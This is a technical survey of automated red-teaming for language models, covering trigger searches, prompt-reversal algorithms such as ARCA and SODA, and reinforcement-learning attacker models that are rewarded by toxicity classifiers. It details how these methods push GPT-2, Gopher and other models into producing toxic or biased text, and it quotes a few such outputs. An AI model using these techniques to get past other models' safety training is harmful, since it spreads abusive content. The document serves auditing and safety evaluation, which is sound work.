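Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, tested how well such a list controls the topic and the stance of the output. They kept the search settings of Wallace and colleagues but changed the targets to sentences about vaccine safety, human-caused climate change, the flat Earth and PizzaGate, a debunked conspiracy theory. For every topic they wrote one list of sentences in support of a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", and one against it, and they made a third by mixing the two. They found 50 triggers for each list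 and drew 20 samples from the smallest GPT-2 for each trigger. These are the average shares of samples that were about the intended topic:

| Topic | Supporting list | Mixed list | Opposing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety | 88% | 83% | 85% |
| Climate change | 85% | 86% | 73% |
| PizzaGate | 17% | 50% | 39% |
| Flat Earth | 17% | 19% | 6% |

The method works well for broad topics and poorly for fringe ones. Heidenreich and Williams suggest that there may be fewer effective triggers for the fringe topics. They also point out that, for every list, at least half of the best trigger's samples were on topic. These maximums probably overstate the triggers' true rates, because 20 samples give a noisy estimate and the highest of 50 noisy estimates tends to be above the true rate. If all 50 triggers had a true rate of 17%, the best would typically score 35% to 40%.

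The experiment also has no baseline for the high averages on vaccines and climate change. Triggers often contain words about the topic, such as "theories", "earth" and "spherical" in one successful flat-Earth trigger. A person could easily get GPT-2 to write about the Earth's shape by typing those words, so an auditor should compare an optimized trigger with a handwritten prompt on the same subject.

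The lists affected stance much less. Triggers for climate change tended to produce text that accepted human-caused warming, and triggers for vaccines tended to produce text against vaccination, whichever side the target sentences took. Target sentences on the other side weakened this tendency at most. In the climate experiments, the best trigger from the opposing list produced text that accepted human-caused warming more reliably than the best trigger from the supporting list. Stance matched the list more closely for the flat Earth and PizzaGate, but so few samples were on topic that Heidenreich and Williams drew no broad conclusions.

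An auditor who finds anti-vaccine text with a list of anti-vaccine sentences might therefore have found it with a list of pro-vaccine sentences too. In that case, the result would reflect how GPT-2 writes about vaccines more than the power of the search. A simple check is to run a second search with targets that take the opposite view. The labels that Wallace and colleagues gave their samples fit the same pattern, since about a fifth of the 345M model's output was about race but not offensive.

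Sheng and colleagues studied whether GPT-2 describes some demographic groups more negatively than others, using 117 negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive descriptions as targets. Unlike Wallace and colleagues, they kept an input between the trigger and the target, such as "The woman was described as". To find triggers that favored one group over another, they added the log-likelihoods of positive descriptions of the favored group and negative descriptions of the other, then subtracted those of the reverse pairings. A trigger that merely makes descriptions of people more likely doesn't raise this objective, because the added and subtracted terms cancel out. In preliminary tests, including the subtracted terms gave stronger results.

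The same idea could help an auditor look for a tone instead of a topic, by subtracting the log-likelihood of neutral sentences about the same subject. If the subtracted part has too much weight, the search can keep improving its score by making the neutral sentences less likely without making the harmful ones more likely, because a log-likelihood can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. Sheng and colleagues found that equal weights worked well.

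The study compared text generated with and without triggers, using 1,000 samples per condition and an automatic classifier to score how each text portrayed a group. The triggers could strengthen GPT-2's existing biases and also reverse them. Human ratings of a subset showed similar trends, with a correlation of 0.69 between the average human and automatic scores. The comparison with untriggered text makes these results easier to interpret than a success rate alone.

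The triggers also led GPT-2 to topics that the researchers had not chosen. One trigger, meant to produce negative text about Black people, contained tokens related to government ministers and UNESCO. It made GPT-2 write about international relations for both Black and white people, but the text about Black people often used words such as "terrorist" and "criminal", while the text about white people often used "diplomat". The search had found a subject on which GPT-2 expressed the attitude specified in the target descriptions, and that subject can be as informative to an auditor as the success rate.

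### What a list misses

The search selects only for harms on the list. A trigger that made GPT-2 reveal private addresses would score badly against thirty racist statements, so the search would discard it. Related harms can still turn up in the samples. In the OpenAI Scholars post, triggers for racist and sexist text also produced homophobic and ableist text. In one experiment, Heidenreich and Williams found a link to a private person's Facebook page, although they had not tried to generate web addresses. Such discoveries depend on someone reading the outputs, and an auditor can't count on them.

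A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Sheng and colleagues call their results a lower bound on GPT-2's vulnerability because a better method might produce stronger effects. The choice of topic matters too. An auditor who had tested only flat-Earth text, for which the rates were low, might have concluded that GPT-2 is difficult to steer, but would have concluded the opposite after testing only vaccines.

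Longer outputs can also turn harmless after a harmful start. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in safety-trained models, a target opening does not guarantee a harmful continuation.

The objective also doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, except through its effect on the likelihood of the targets. Wallace and colleagues describe their GPT-2 triggers as nonsensical, and Sheng and colleagues expected the same of theirs, since the search can put any token in any position and many tokens are only parts of words. The OpenAI Scholars post describes trying to make triggers more natural by considering only tokens that GPT-2 itself would predict, but doesn't report how well this worked. Even if it worked, the search would still look for the prompt that makes the listed sentences most likely.

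Maximizing the likelihood of a list of harmful sentences is a poor way to find ordinary prompts with harmful continuations. Suppose GPT-2 responds to a polite question about a neighbor with an insult in one sample out of twenty. Many different insults are possible, so each of the thirty listed sentences may still be extremely improbable after that question. A meaningless string that makes those sentences slightly more likely will get a higher score, so the search will keep the string and drop the question, even though the question is more worrying because someone might actually ask it.

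## Finding a prompt for one exact output

The strictest fixed-target search has a single target and accepts a prompt only if the model produces exactly that text under greedy decoding, so a paraphrase counts as a failure. Jones and colleagues call this reversing a model, because the auditor starts from an output and looks for a prompt that leads to it.

The targets came from CivilComments, a dataset of comments on online articles that people rated for toxicity. Out of 1.8 million comments, the targets were the shortest ones that at least half of the annotators had called toxic: 68 of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. The prompts had two to eight tokens, and each search algorithm ran five times per target, with different random starts.

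Some outputs can't be reached by any prompt under these rules, so some failures are not caused by the search algorithm. GPT-2 has about 2.5 billion possible prompts of two tokens and about 127 trillion possible outputs of three. Greedy decoding gives each prompt only one output, so two-token prompts can reach at most one three-token output in 50,257. This limit disappears once the prompt is as long as the output, and we can't use it to identify which of the 592 comments are out of reach. Comments that people wrote are also far more likely than random strings.

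### Why the prompt may not copy the target

The easiest way to make a language model write a particular text is to put that text in the prompt, preferably several times, so that the model continues the repetition. A prompt like this would show only that the model repeats text, so Jones and colleagues required that the prompt and the output share no tokens.

Rejecting only exact copies of target tokens would still allow near-copies in the prompt, such as "Senators" for "senator". The filter therefore compares tokens in lowercase and without spaces. It rejects any prompt token of more than three characters that starts with all but the last letter of a target token, or that is itself the start of one. This still allows "senate" when the target is "senator".

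Jones and colleagues found that these rules matched an intuitive idea of overlap, but one of their published prompts, "HUSH NY tv", contains its own output, "hush", in capitals. The tokenizer probably split the capitalized word into short pieces that each passed the check. An auditor can catch such cases by also comparing the prompt and output as ordinary text.

### Averaging gradients over random tokens

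ARCA updates one token at a time, like the swap loop in the first section. It can also change the output during a search, but in reversal the output is fixed and only the prompt changes. What matters here is how ARCA picks candidates for a position. It tries 32 random tokens there, computes the gradient of log p(o | x) with each of them in place, and averages the 32 gradients. It then ranks every token v in the vocabulary by

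e_v · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₃₂) / 32,

where e_v is the embedding of v and g₁ to g₃₂ are the gradients. The 32 versions of the prompt fit in one batch, so the gradients need only a single backward pass. ARCA computes the true objective for the 32 tokens with the highest rank and puts the best one into the prompt. It stops when greedy decoding produces the target, or after 50 rounds.

In the published pseudocode, ARCA takes the best of the 32 candidates even if it is worse than the token it replaces, so the objective can fall from one step to the next. This may help the search move on from a prompt that no single swap improves.

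Averaging gradients can reverse which tokens the estimate favors. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each token's embedding is a single number and the gradient at the current token is 1, so the usual estimate favors tokens with larger embeddings. At four random tokens the gradients are −3, −2, 1 and −2, which average −1.5, so the averaged estimate favors tokens with smaller embeddings. The average is the better guide if the objective rises with the embedding only near the current token and falls elsewhere. Jones and colleagues suspect that averaging helps because it makes the estimate less noisy and because a single gradient becomes less accurate for tokens far from the current one.

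ARCA was compared with two earlier algorithms. One of them, AutoPrompt (2020), also tests 32 candidates per position for up to 50 rounds, but ranks them with a single gradient, taken at the current token. Since the target output is fixed, any advantage of ARCA over AutoPrompt comes from averaging gradients.

The other algorithm, GBDA (Gradient-Based Distributional Attack), searches over probabilities instead of tokens. It keeps a table with one row per position in the prompt and one column per token in the vocabulary, which comes to about 300,000 numbers for a six-token prompt. Each row gives the probabilities of the tokens at that position. Probabilities can change in small steps, so GBDA can use ordinary gradient methods, with blends of tokens in place of random draws. Replacing a choice between separate options with a smooth one is called a continuous relaxation. At the end, GBDA takes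 the most probable token in each row. As He and Glass found with their own relaxed inputs, a blend that works can stop working when real tokens replace it.

### How often the searches succeeded

ARCA nearly always had the highest success rate on both GPT-2 and GPT-J, and its relative lead was largest for longer targets. But all three algorithms failed more than half the time on three-token targets. GBDA succeeded on these less than 1% of the time with GPT-2 and found almost no valid prompts with GPT-J, even though its runs took 20.4 seconds on average. ARCA took 11.5 seconds to return a correct prompt for a three-token target.

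Some targets may be unreachable, so Jones and colleagues also report a normalized success rate, which counts only targets that at least one run of any algorithm reached. For three-token targets on GPT-2, the normalized rate, averaged over prompt lengths, was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

At each prompt length, normalizing multiplies every algorithm's rate by the same factor, so all of them look more successful but their ranking stays the same. GBDA's rate rose from under 1% to 4%, which suggests that all the runs together reached only a minority of the 592 targets.

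The normalized rate also overstates how well a search does on reachable targets, because it drops the hardest ones. Suppose an algorithm has a 5% chance of reaching a certain target in each run, and no other algorithm can reach it. Five runs will all miss it 77% of the time, and the target is then excluded from the calculation. Otherwise, the algorithm's measured success rate on that target is at least 20%.

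In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested the algorithms on cases where brute force had shown that a working prompt existed. ARCA failed to find one in nearly 90% of them. The study also confirmed ARCA's lead over GBDA. When the search controlled up to 30 tokens near the end of a conversation, ARCA made GPT-2 produce a toxic target of one to three tokens in 84% of cases and GBDA in 16%. A weak optimizer is therefore a likely explanation for many failures, even when it is the best of those compared.

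Success rates also depend on the choice of targets. The single-token searches in *What's the Magic Word?* succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the actual next token in a Wikipedia passage, but only 46% of the time for tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary of Falcon-7B. A success rate on common insults is therefore weak evidence of how often a search would succeed on rarer phrases of the same length.

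### Names of senators

Jones and colleagues repeated the test with the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. Many of the nonsensical results were lists of capitalized words, so they ran a second version that allowed only lowercase tokens in the prompt. These are the average success rates over all prompt lengths:

| Model and allowed tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any | 72% | 58% |
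| GPT-2, lowercase | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J, any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J, lowercase | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. ARCA's lead grew when the rules excluded the easy solutions, from 14 to 25 percentage points on GPT-2 and from 8 to 15 on GPT-J.

A senator's name is harmless by itself, so only the prompts make these results interesting. The prompt "Oklahoma Senator" made GPT-2 output John Cornyn, who represents Texas. "Florida governor" produced Rick Scott, who had held that office earlier. Other prompts paired a name with an accusation or an insult. An auditor looking for defamation could fix a person's name as the output and read the prompts that reversal finds. But the search looks for any prompt that produces the name, so the number of false associations it finds isn't an estimate of how often GPT-2 gets facts about senators wrong.

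### Getting readable prompts

Many of the successful prompts were gibberish. To find more natural ones, Jones and colleagues added a perplexity term, which rewards a prompt that the language model itself considers likely. For a prompt of m tokens, the term is

(log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)) / (m − 1).

The weights tested for the perplexity term were 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose a string of word fragments gives the target a log-probability of −0.5 and has an average log-probability of −11 per token, while a more ordinary phrase gives the target −1.5 and averages −5 per token. Without the perplexity term, the fragments score higher, at −0.5 against −1.5. With a weight of 0.5, the phrase scores higher, at −4 against −6. But the phrase gives the target a probability of only 22%, compared with 61% for the fragments, so the target may no longer be the greedy output.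 A weight that is too high can produce fluent prompts that don't lead to the target.

The second change was to fix the opening words of the prompt. Jones and colleagues used "She said", "Did you hear that" and the names of two public figures, and let the search choose only the tokens after them. This lets an auditor look for prompts about a particular person or situation, but the rest of the prompt may still read badly. One result was "She said dude get", which GPT-2 completed with an obscenity.

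The most natural prompt-output pairs can also be the least harmful. For example, "winners and" leads to "losers", "guinea" leads to "pig", and "imposed the" leads to "death penalty". The search counts these as successes because the outputs match exactly, but the annotators had judged "losers" as a complete comment, not as the end of a common phrase. A prompt can also make an output more harmful. One prompt names people from an African country, and GPT-2 continues by calling them unable to read, a description that would be much milder without the prompt. The objective checks only whether the output matches, so the auditor has to judge the prompt and output together.

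The objective doesn't penalize hostile prompts. Jones and colleagues published ten randomly chosen GPT-2 prompts from searches without the perplexity term, and most contain an insult or an obscenity.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether a better model leads to more natural prompts. For each prompt length from two to eight tokens, they took 100 prompts that led to two-token toxic targets, again found without the perplexity term, and measured their log-perplexity with GPT-3. The GPT-J prompts scored 1.8 lower on average than the GPT-2 prompts, with differences from 0.6 to 5.0 depending on the length. If these are natural logarithms, a difference of 1.8 means about one-sixth the perplexity. They conclude that prompts become more natural with scale, but they compared only two models, which also had different training data, so scale may not be the reason.

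### Trying the prompts on GPT-3

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, so Jones and colleagues tested whether prompts found on GPT-2 also work on GPT-3. They gave GPT-3 a sample of 100 three-token prompts that had led GPT-2 to produce two-token toxic comments. Half produced the target's first token, but only 4 produced the whole target. Jones and colleagues read the outputs by hand and judged 20% of them toxic according to the main text, or 21% according to the appendix.

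With 100 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. The experiment has no comparison with handwritten hostile prompts, and neither do the trigger experiments of Wallace and colleagues. Many of the GPT-2 prompts probably contained insults, as most of the ten published ones do, and GPT-3 might have responded to handwritten insults with toxic text just as often.

The result also shows that an exact target can miss many toxic outputs. If the auditor had counted only the specified comments, GPT-3's success rate would have been 4%, and about 16 other toxic outputs would have counted as failures. Reversal proves that a model can produce a particular text from a particular prompt. It doesn't estimate how often people will enter that prompt or cover the many other ways to express the same abuse.

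### Later reversal methods

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, changed both the objective and the search. Their objective for text compares each target token with the most probable token at the same step:

(max p₁ − p(o₁ | x)) + (max p₂ − p(o₂ | x, o₁)) + … + (max pₙ − p(oₙ | x, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)),

where max pᵢ is the highest probability of any token at step i. The search minimizes this sum, which is zero exactly when every target token has the highest probability at its step. It therefore measures the greedy criterion more directly than log-likelihood does. In the earlier two-token example, log-likelihood favored the prompt that fails under greedy decoding. Under the new objective that prompt scores 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15, while the prompt that works scores zero and is correctly preferred.

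Skapars and colleagues' algorithm, SODA (Sparse One-hot Discrete Adam), uses a continuous relaxation, as GBDA does. It repeatedly shrinks the numbers in its table toward zero, resets the optimizer at intervals, and checks at every step whether the highest-scoring tokens already solve the problem. On TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, they tested how often each algorithm could recover a random input from the 25 tokens of output it had produced. SODA recovered the exact input in 3.6% of cases and ARCA in 1.6%. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which tests swaps at random positions and keeps the best, did so in 1.7%. This version of ARCA was a reimplementation that, unlike the original, accepted a swap only if it improved the objective.

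These rates are much lower than ARCA's 58%, but Skapars and colleagues were trying to recover the original input, while an auditor can use any prompt that works. The share of SODA's working prompts that differed from the original fell from 98.2% for one-token outputs to 92.0% for three tokens, 48.8% for ten and zero for fifty. Short toxic targets probably also have many working prompts, so finding one gives no reason to think that a user who received the text typed that prompt.

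The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how often the search fails when a working prompt exists. For three-token outputs, SODA recovered the original input in 3.1% of cases. Originals made up 8.0% of the working prompts it found, so it must have found some working prompt in about 39% of cases. Every output came from an input of at most three tokens, so a working prompt always existed, and SODA failed to find one about three times in five. These searches had only 1,000 steps, and longer ones might have found more.

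Other researchers train a second model to generate prompts instead of starting a new search for every target. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models* describes a 160-million-parameter model trained to predict text from back to front. Given a toxic string, it generates text that might have come before, which guides a beam search for prompts. On the base model Pythia-160M, the resulting prompts made toxic continuations more likely than GCG's prompts did.

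A reverse model trained on ordinary text learns what usually comes before a phrase, which isn't necessarily what makes a particular language model produce it. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) addresses this by training the prompt writer on data from the target model and rewarding prompts that give the desired string a high log-probability. The trained writer can also work from a description of a behavior instead of an exact string. *PTP* (2026) instead trains an inverse model on reversed text collected from the target model. As in Jones and colleagues' work, any prompt that leads to the output counts as a solution.

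Training an inverse model takes more compute at the start but little for each additional target. It also limits the search to prompts that resemble the training data. When Skapars and colleagues trained inverse models on 25-token outputs, the one trained on children's stories recovered 29.4% of inputs taken from such stories, but only 0.2% of random token sequences. This bias toward natural text could help an auditor who wants prompts that people might type. Skapars and colleagues expect a direct search to work better for rare strings deliberately trained into a model as hidden triggers.

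## Maximizing a toxicity classifier's score by trial and reward

An auditor can find toxic text in any wording by scoring each output with a toxicity classifier and searching for prompts that lead to high scores. The auditor doesn't have to write target sentences in advance, so the search can find insults that no one thought of. The search also works without the model's weights, because it needs only outputs and their scores.

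### The expected score

The value of a prompt x under the classifier objective is the average score of its possible outputs, with each output o weighted by its probability:

r(x) = Σₒ p(o | x) c(o)

There are far too many outputs to add up, so an auditor samples a few and averages their scores.

In the earlier example, GPT-2 answers a polite question about a neighbor with an insult in one sample out of twenty. If the classifier gives any insult 0.9 and any other output 0.02, the question's expected score is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064, about three times the 0.02 expected for a question that never leads to an insult.

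Researchers often transform the score before averaging it, and this can change which prompt wins. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used −log(1 − c), which grows quickly as the score approaches 1. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, used log c, which falls quickly as the score approaches 0. Here are two invented prompts with two equally likely outputs each:

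| | Scores of the outputs | Average score | Average −log(1 − c) | Average log c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.9 and 0.001 | 0.45 | 1.15 | −3.51 |
| Prompt B | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 | −1.20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, prompt A produces toxic output half the time and prompt B never does. The average of log c is still higher for B, because one very harmless output lowers A's average more than the toxic one raises it. This version is therefore a poor choice for an auditor who wants prompts that occasionally produce something terrible.

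### Training a model to write prompts

Sampling an output blocks the gradient that token swaps rely on, so most researchers train a second language model, the attacker, to write prompts for the target model. Let π(x) be the probability that the attacker writes prompt x. The quantity to maximize is the expected score over all the prompts it might write:

J = Σₓ π(x) r(x)

Changing the attacker's weights changes π(x) but not r(x), which depends only on the target model and the classifier. The gradient with respect to those weights is therefore

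∇J = Σₓ r(x) ∇π(x).

This sum runs over every possible prompt, so nobody can compute it directly. However, the derivative of log π(x) is ∇π(x) / π(x), so we can replace ∇π(x) with π(x) ∇log π(x):

∇J = Σₓ π(x) r(x) ∇log π(x)

Now each prompt is weighted by the probability that the attacker writes it. The sum is an average over the attacker's own prompts, and a batch of them gives an estimate. The score of a single sampled output can stand in for r(x), since it equals r(x) on average. This is the REINFORCE gradient, named after one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. One round of training goes like this:

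1. The attacker writes a batch of prompts.
2. The target model produces an output from each prompt.
3. The classifier scores the outputs.
4. The training program adjusts the attacker's weights along the average of c(o) ∇log π(x).

Since scores are never negative, this update pushes up the probability of every sampled prompt, by different amounts. Subtracting a baseline, usually close to the average score, makes the gradient estimate less noisy. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because the probabilities π(x) add up to 1, so the sum of π(x) ∇log π(x) is zero.

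Suppose four outputs score 0.02, 0.01, 0.90 and 0.03, with an average of 0.24. After subtracting the average, the weights are −0.22, −0.23, 0.66 and −0.21. The update makes the third prompt more likely and the other three less likely. It reinforces every token in the third prompt, including any that had nothing to do with the toxic output, and separating the useful tokens from the others takes many more rounds.

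Rewarding the attacker only for the classifier's score does not keep its prompts readable, so researchers usually subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from those of the language model it started as.

### When toxic outputs are rare

Sampling provides little useful signal for the update if the target model almost never produces toxic text. If one output in 10,000 is toxic, the chance that a batch of 100 contains any is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. An auditor would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Until then, training follows small differences between the scores of harmless outputs, such as 0.02 and 0.01. If the classifier gives only 0 or 1, every score in the batch is 0 and so is the update, a problem called sparse reward.

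Even the first toxic output can mislead the attacker. If one prompt in 10,000 reliably leads to abuse, finding it is very informative. But if every prompt has the same 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to abuse, the toxic output was luck, and the update still favors the prompt that happened to precede it.

A fixed-target objective is easier to optimize while the target is still far too improbable to appear in a sample, because the target's log-likelihood can rise noticeably even when the expected toxicity score hardly changes.

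The usual remedy is to start from prompts that already work. Perez and colleagues first sampled questions from an untrained attacker, and 3.7% of them led to offensive replies. They then fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions, which raised the rate to 8.7%, before starting reinforcement learning. With their batch size of 16, this increased the chance that a batch would contain at least one offensive reply from 45% to 77%. Fine-tuning first makes reinforcement learning practical, but it requires failures common enough to find without optimization, and it starts the search near those failures.

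### Questions for a 280-billion-parameter base model

Perez and colleagues targeted Gopher, a base model that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. They used a handwritten prompt to make it act as a chatbot, so their results describe its behavior with that particular prompt.

The attacker was also Gopher, given the start of a list of questions to ask someone. The classifier was a smaller Gopher, which the researchers had fine-tuned on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. It judged each reply in the context of the question, with a threshold of 0.5. Perez and colleagues compared several ways of getting questions, including those people had written for the same conversations:

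| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Attacker shown successful examples | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on successes | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
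| Reinforcement learning, penalty 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

Lowering the penalty weight from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the rate of offensive replies but also made the questions much more alike. In the most successful run, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if no one could see it. The 42.3% rate therefore mostly reflects replies to one kind of question. The untrained attacker had a far lower rate, but its 500,000 questions led to 18,444 offensive replies on many subjects, from which an auditor could probably learn more about Gopher.

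These replies show the objective's main advantage, which is that it can find offensive text that an auditor would be unlikely to include in a list of target sentences. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them did not appear in the human conversations used to train the classifier. The classifier therefore flagged offensive replies containing phrases absent from its training data. One example of text an auditor would probably not list is a recurring joke about dyslexic people, which the researchers traced to 546 copies in Gopher's training data.

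### A classifier built from the model's own sentences

An existing classifier may not suit a particular model's output, so in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a new one for GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2. They sampled 80,000 sentences from the model without a prompt and labeled them with an existing toxicity classifier instead of human readers. Fewer than 1% were toxic, so they added paraphrases to balance the two classes before training an ensemble of five classifiers. On held-out sentences, the ensemble correctly classified 76% of the toxic ones and more than 99% of the non-toxic ones.

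The attacker was GPT-2-large, trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. Its reward combined the new classifiers' score with a bonus for prompts that differed from others in the same batch. The resulting prompts led to toxic text 31% of the time, according to the classifier that had supplied the original labels.

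The 31% rate is more than thirty times the rate for unprompted sentences, but unprompted sentences are a weak baseline. Many of the published prompts mention women, gay people or the police, and a person could write prompts on those subjects in a few minutes. Casper and colleagues also labeled sentences as toxic at scores as low as 0.1. If they used the same threshold for the final count, the 31% would include many outputs that would count as harmless in a typical audit.

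Without the diversity bonus, the attacker wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none led to toxic text. An attacker can evidently become repetitive before it finds a prompt that works. With so few toxic outputs to learn from, this one may have settled on a pattern that scored slightly better than its first attempts.

Casper and colleagues also question the point of searching with an existing classifier, because developers could instead use it to filter harmful text from the training data or the outputs. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, reply that filtering outputs can take a lot of computation, since a model may need several attempts to produce one that passes, and may never succeed. Casper's objection matters less for an auditor, because a search can reveal which prompts lead to harmful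 outputs and how ordinary those prompts are, whereas a filter just blocks the outputs one at a time.

### Rewarding new prompts

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the attacker close to ordinary language, which is varied, so one might expect it to prevent repetition. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give the formula for the attacker that would be best under a penalty of weight β. It writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

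π₀(x) exp(r(x) / β),

where π₀ is the original language model. If β is 0.1, a prompt with an expected score of 0.5 gains a factor of e⁴, or about 55, over a prompt with a score of 0.1. If β is 0.001, the weight that Hong and colleagues used, the factor is e⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷³. No difference in how natural two short prompts sound can make up for that, so the best attacker would write almost nothing but the highest-scoring prompts. Raising β restores variety, but in Hong and colleagues' experiments it also made toxic outputs less common.

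Hong and colleagues reward the attacker for writing prompts unlike its earlier ones. One reward falls when a prompt shares word sequences with earlier prompts, and another falls when its meaning is similar to theirs, as measured by sentence embeddings. They also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for writing more randomly.

Suppose the novelty reward is minus the similarity to earlier prompts, and is added to the toxicity score. A prompt with a toxicity score of 0.9 that the attacker has written many times has a similarity of 1, so its total reward is −0.1. A prompt with a score of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2 gets 0.5, so training now favors it. But a completely new prompt that leads to harmless text, with a score of 0.02, also gets a higher reward than the repeated one. If novelty counts for too much, the attacker can earn its reward by writing varied prompts that don't lead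 to harmful text.

Hong and colleagues tested this on the smallest GPT-2, further trained on film reviews. It had no instruction or safety training, so it still counts as a base model. The attacker, another small GPT-2, received the first four words of a review and added a few more, and the target continued the text. Across 100,000 prompts, the novelty rewards produced about as many toxic outputs as plain reinforcement learning, and the prompts were clearly more varied. Sampling the attacker's tokens more randomly also increased variety, but by much less. The entropy bonus alone did not reduce the overlap in wording, which suggests that an attacker needs a record of what it has already tried.

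Hong and colleagues also report more variety than with Casper and colleagues' bonus, but the two studies may not have used the same bonus. Hong and colleagues describe it as rewarding varied outputs, whereas Casper and colleagues describe it as rewarding varied prompts.

In a later test by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards made the attacker less successful than plain PPO. The test, reported in *CALM*, was to find harmless prompts about US senators that lead to toxic text. The reward was 1 if the output contained a word from a list of offensive terms and the prompt did not, and 0 otherwise. A reward like this is often zero for every prompt in a batch.

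Zheng and colleagues' own method, Curiosity-Driven Auditing, gives the bonus for individual tokens instead of whole prompts. It trains small networks to predict the outputs of fixed random networks from a token's embedding. The predictions are worse for tokens the attacker has rarely used, so larger errors earn larger bonuses. The attacker can therefore learn from the bonus before it finds any toxic output. The method beat both alternatives by more than 35% on GPT-2 and 50% on Llama-3-8B, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time after about 15,000 queries. The bonus doesn't indicate which unusual tokens are likely to lead to abusive text, so very rare behavior remains hard to find.

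### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues change what the attacker is trained to do. Instead of maximizing the reward, it should write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, R(x). If three prompts have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, the attacker should write them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas an attacker that maximizes reward would always write the first. Lee and colleagues use a method called GFlowNet, which minimizes

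(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²,

where Z is a learned number that should end up equal to the sum of all rewards, 10 in this example. The loss is zero when π(x) = R(x) / Z. If the attacker writes the second prompt 60% of the time, the update makes it less likely, even though it leads to toxic text. REINFORCE without a baseline would keep making it more likely.

The reward is not simply the toxicity score, however. It is

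R(x) = exp(average of log c(o) / β) × π₀(x)^(1/γ),

with β set to 0.1 and γ to 1. The first factor is the geometric mean of the scores raised to the tenth power, so a prompt that scores 0.9 gets 1,024 times the reward of one that scores 0.45. The second factor favors prompts that the original language model finds likely, and it can matter even more. Lee and colleagues show two grammatical prompts with nearly the same toxicity score whose log-probabilities are about −26 and −83. The difference makes one reward more than 10²⁴ times the other, so the attacker would practically never write the less likely prompt.

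Since β and γ are hard to balance, Lee and colleagues add a second stage. They save every prompt from the first stage that passes thresholds for both toxicity and naturalness. Then they start again from the original attacker and train it to imitate the saved prompts, weighting them equally. This takes less than 5% of the total training time.

They compared the methods on the smallest GPT-2, using 10,000 prompts from each. GFlowNet achieved a high rate of toxic outputs and high variety, even without the second stage. PPO with Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards found effective but less varied prompts. REINFORCE ended up repeating a single prompt. It did the same on one safety-trained model and still had a 98% success rate, so a success rate means little without a count of different prompts.

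Sparse rewards can also make these searches fail on safety-trained models. Against two such models, PPO with novelty rewards never found a prompt that scored above 0.2. On one of them, GFlowNet with the second stage succeeded with 85% of its prompts. An auditor who had used only PPO on that model would have seen no toxic outputs and might have wrongly concluded that it could not produce them.

Variety is also hard to measure. Yun and colleagues found that GFlowNet's prompts could seem varied when measured by embedding similarity, even though nearly all fell into a few categories of harm, such as privacy violations. They instead sort prompts into categories and measure variety across those.

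Active Attacks periodically trains the target model to refuse the prompts found so far, so that they stop earning a reward and the search moves on. It also resets the attacker, which would otherwise keep writing its old prompts. The extra training adds about 6% to the running time. The paper tests the method by training one copy of a target model to refuse prompts from Active Attacks and another to refuse prompts from GFlowNet. Prompts from Active Attacks worked 31.28% of the time on the copy trained against GFlowNet, while GFlowNet's prompts worked 0.07% of the time on the copy trained against Active Attacks.

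Yun and colleagues tested the method only on instruction-tuned models, so its value for base models is unproven. An auditor could train a base model to give harmless continuations instead of refusals. But later rounds would then find prompts that work on the changed model, and the auditor would have to test them again on the original.

The evidence on base models is thinner than the number of studies suggests:

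| Study | Base models tested | Other models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Gopher, with a chatbot prompt | None |
| Casper and colleagues | GPT-2-XL | GPT-3 text-davinci-002, for false statements |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-2 with further training on film reviews | GPT2-alpaca, Dolly-v2-7B, Llama-2-7B-chat |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 | Dolly-v2-7B, Gemma-2B-it, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
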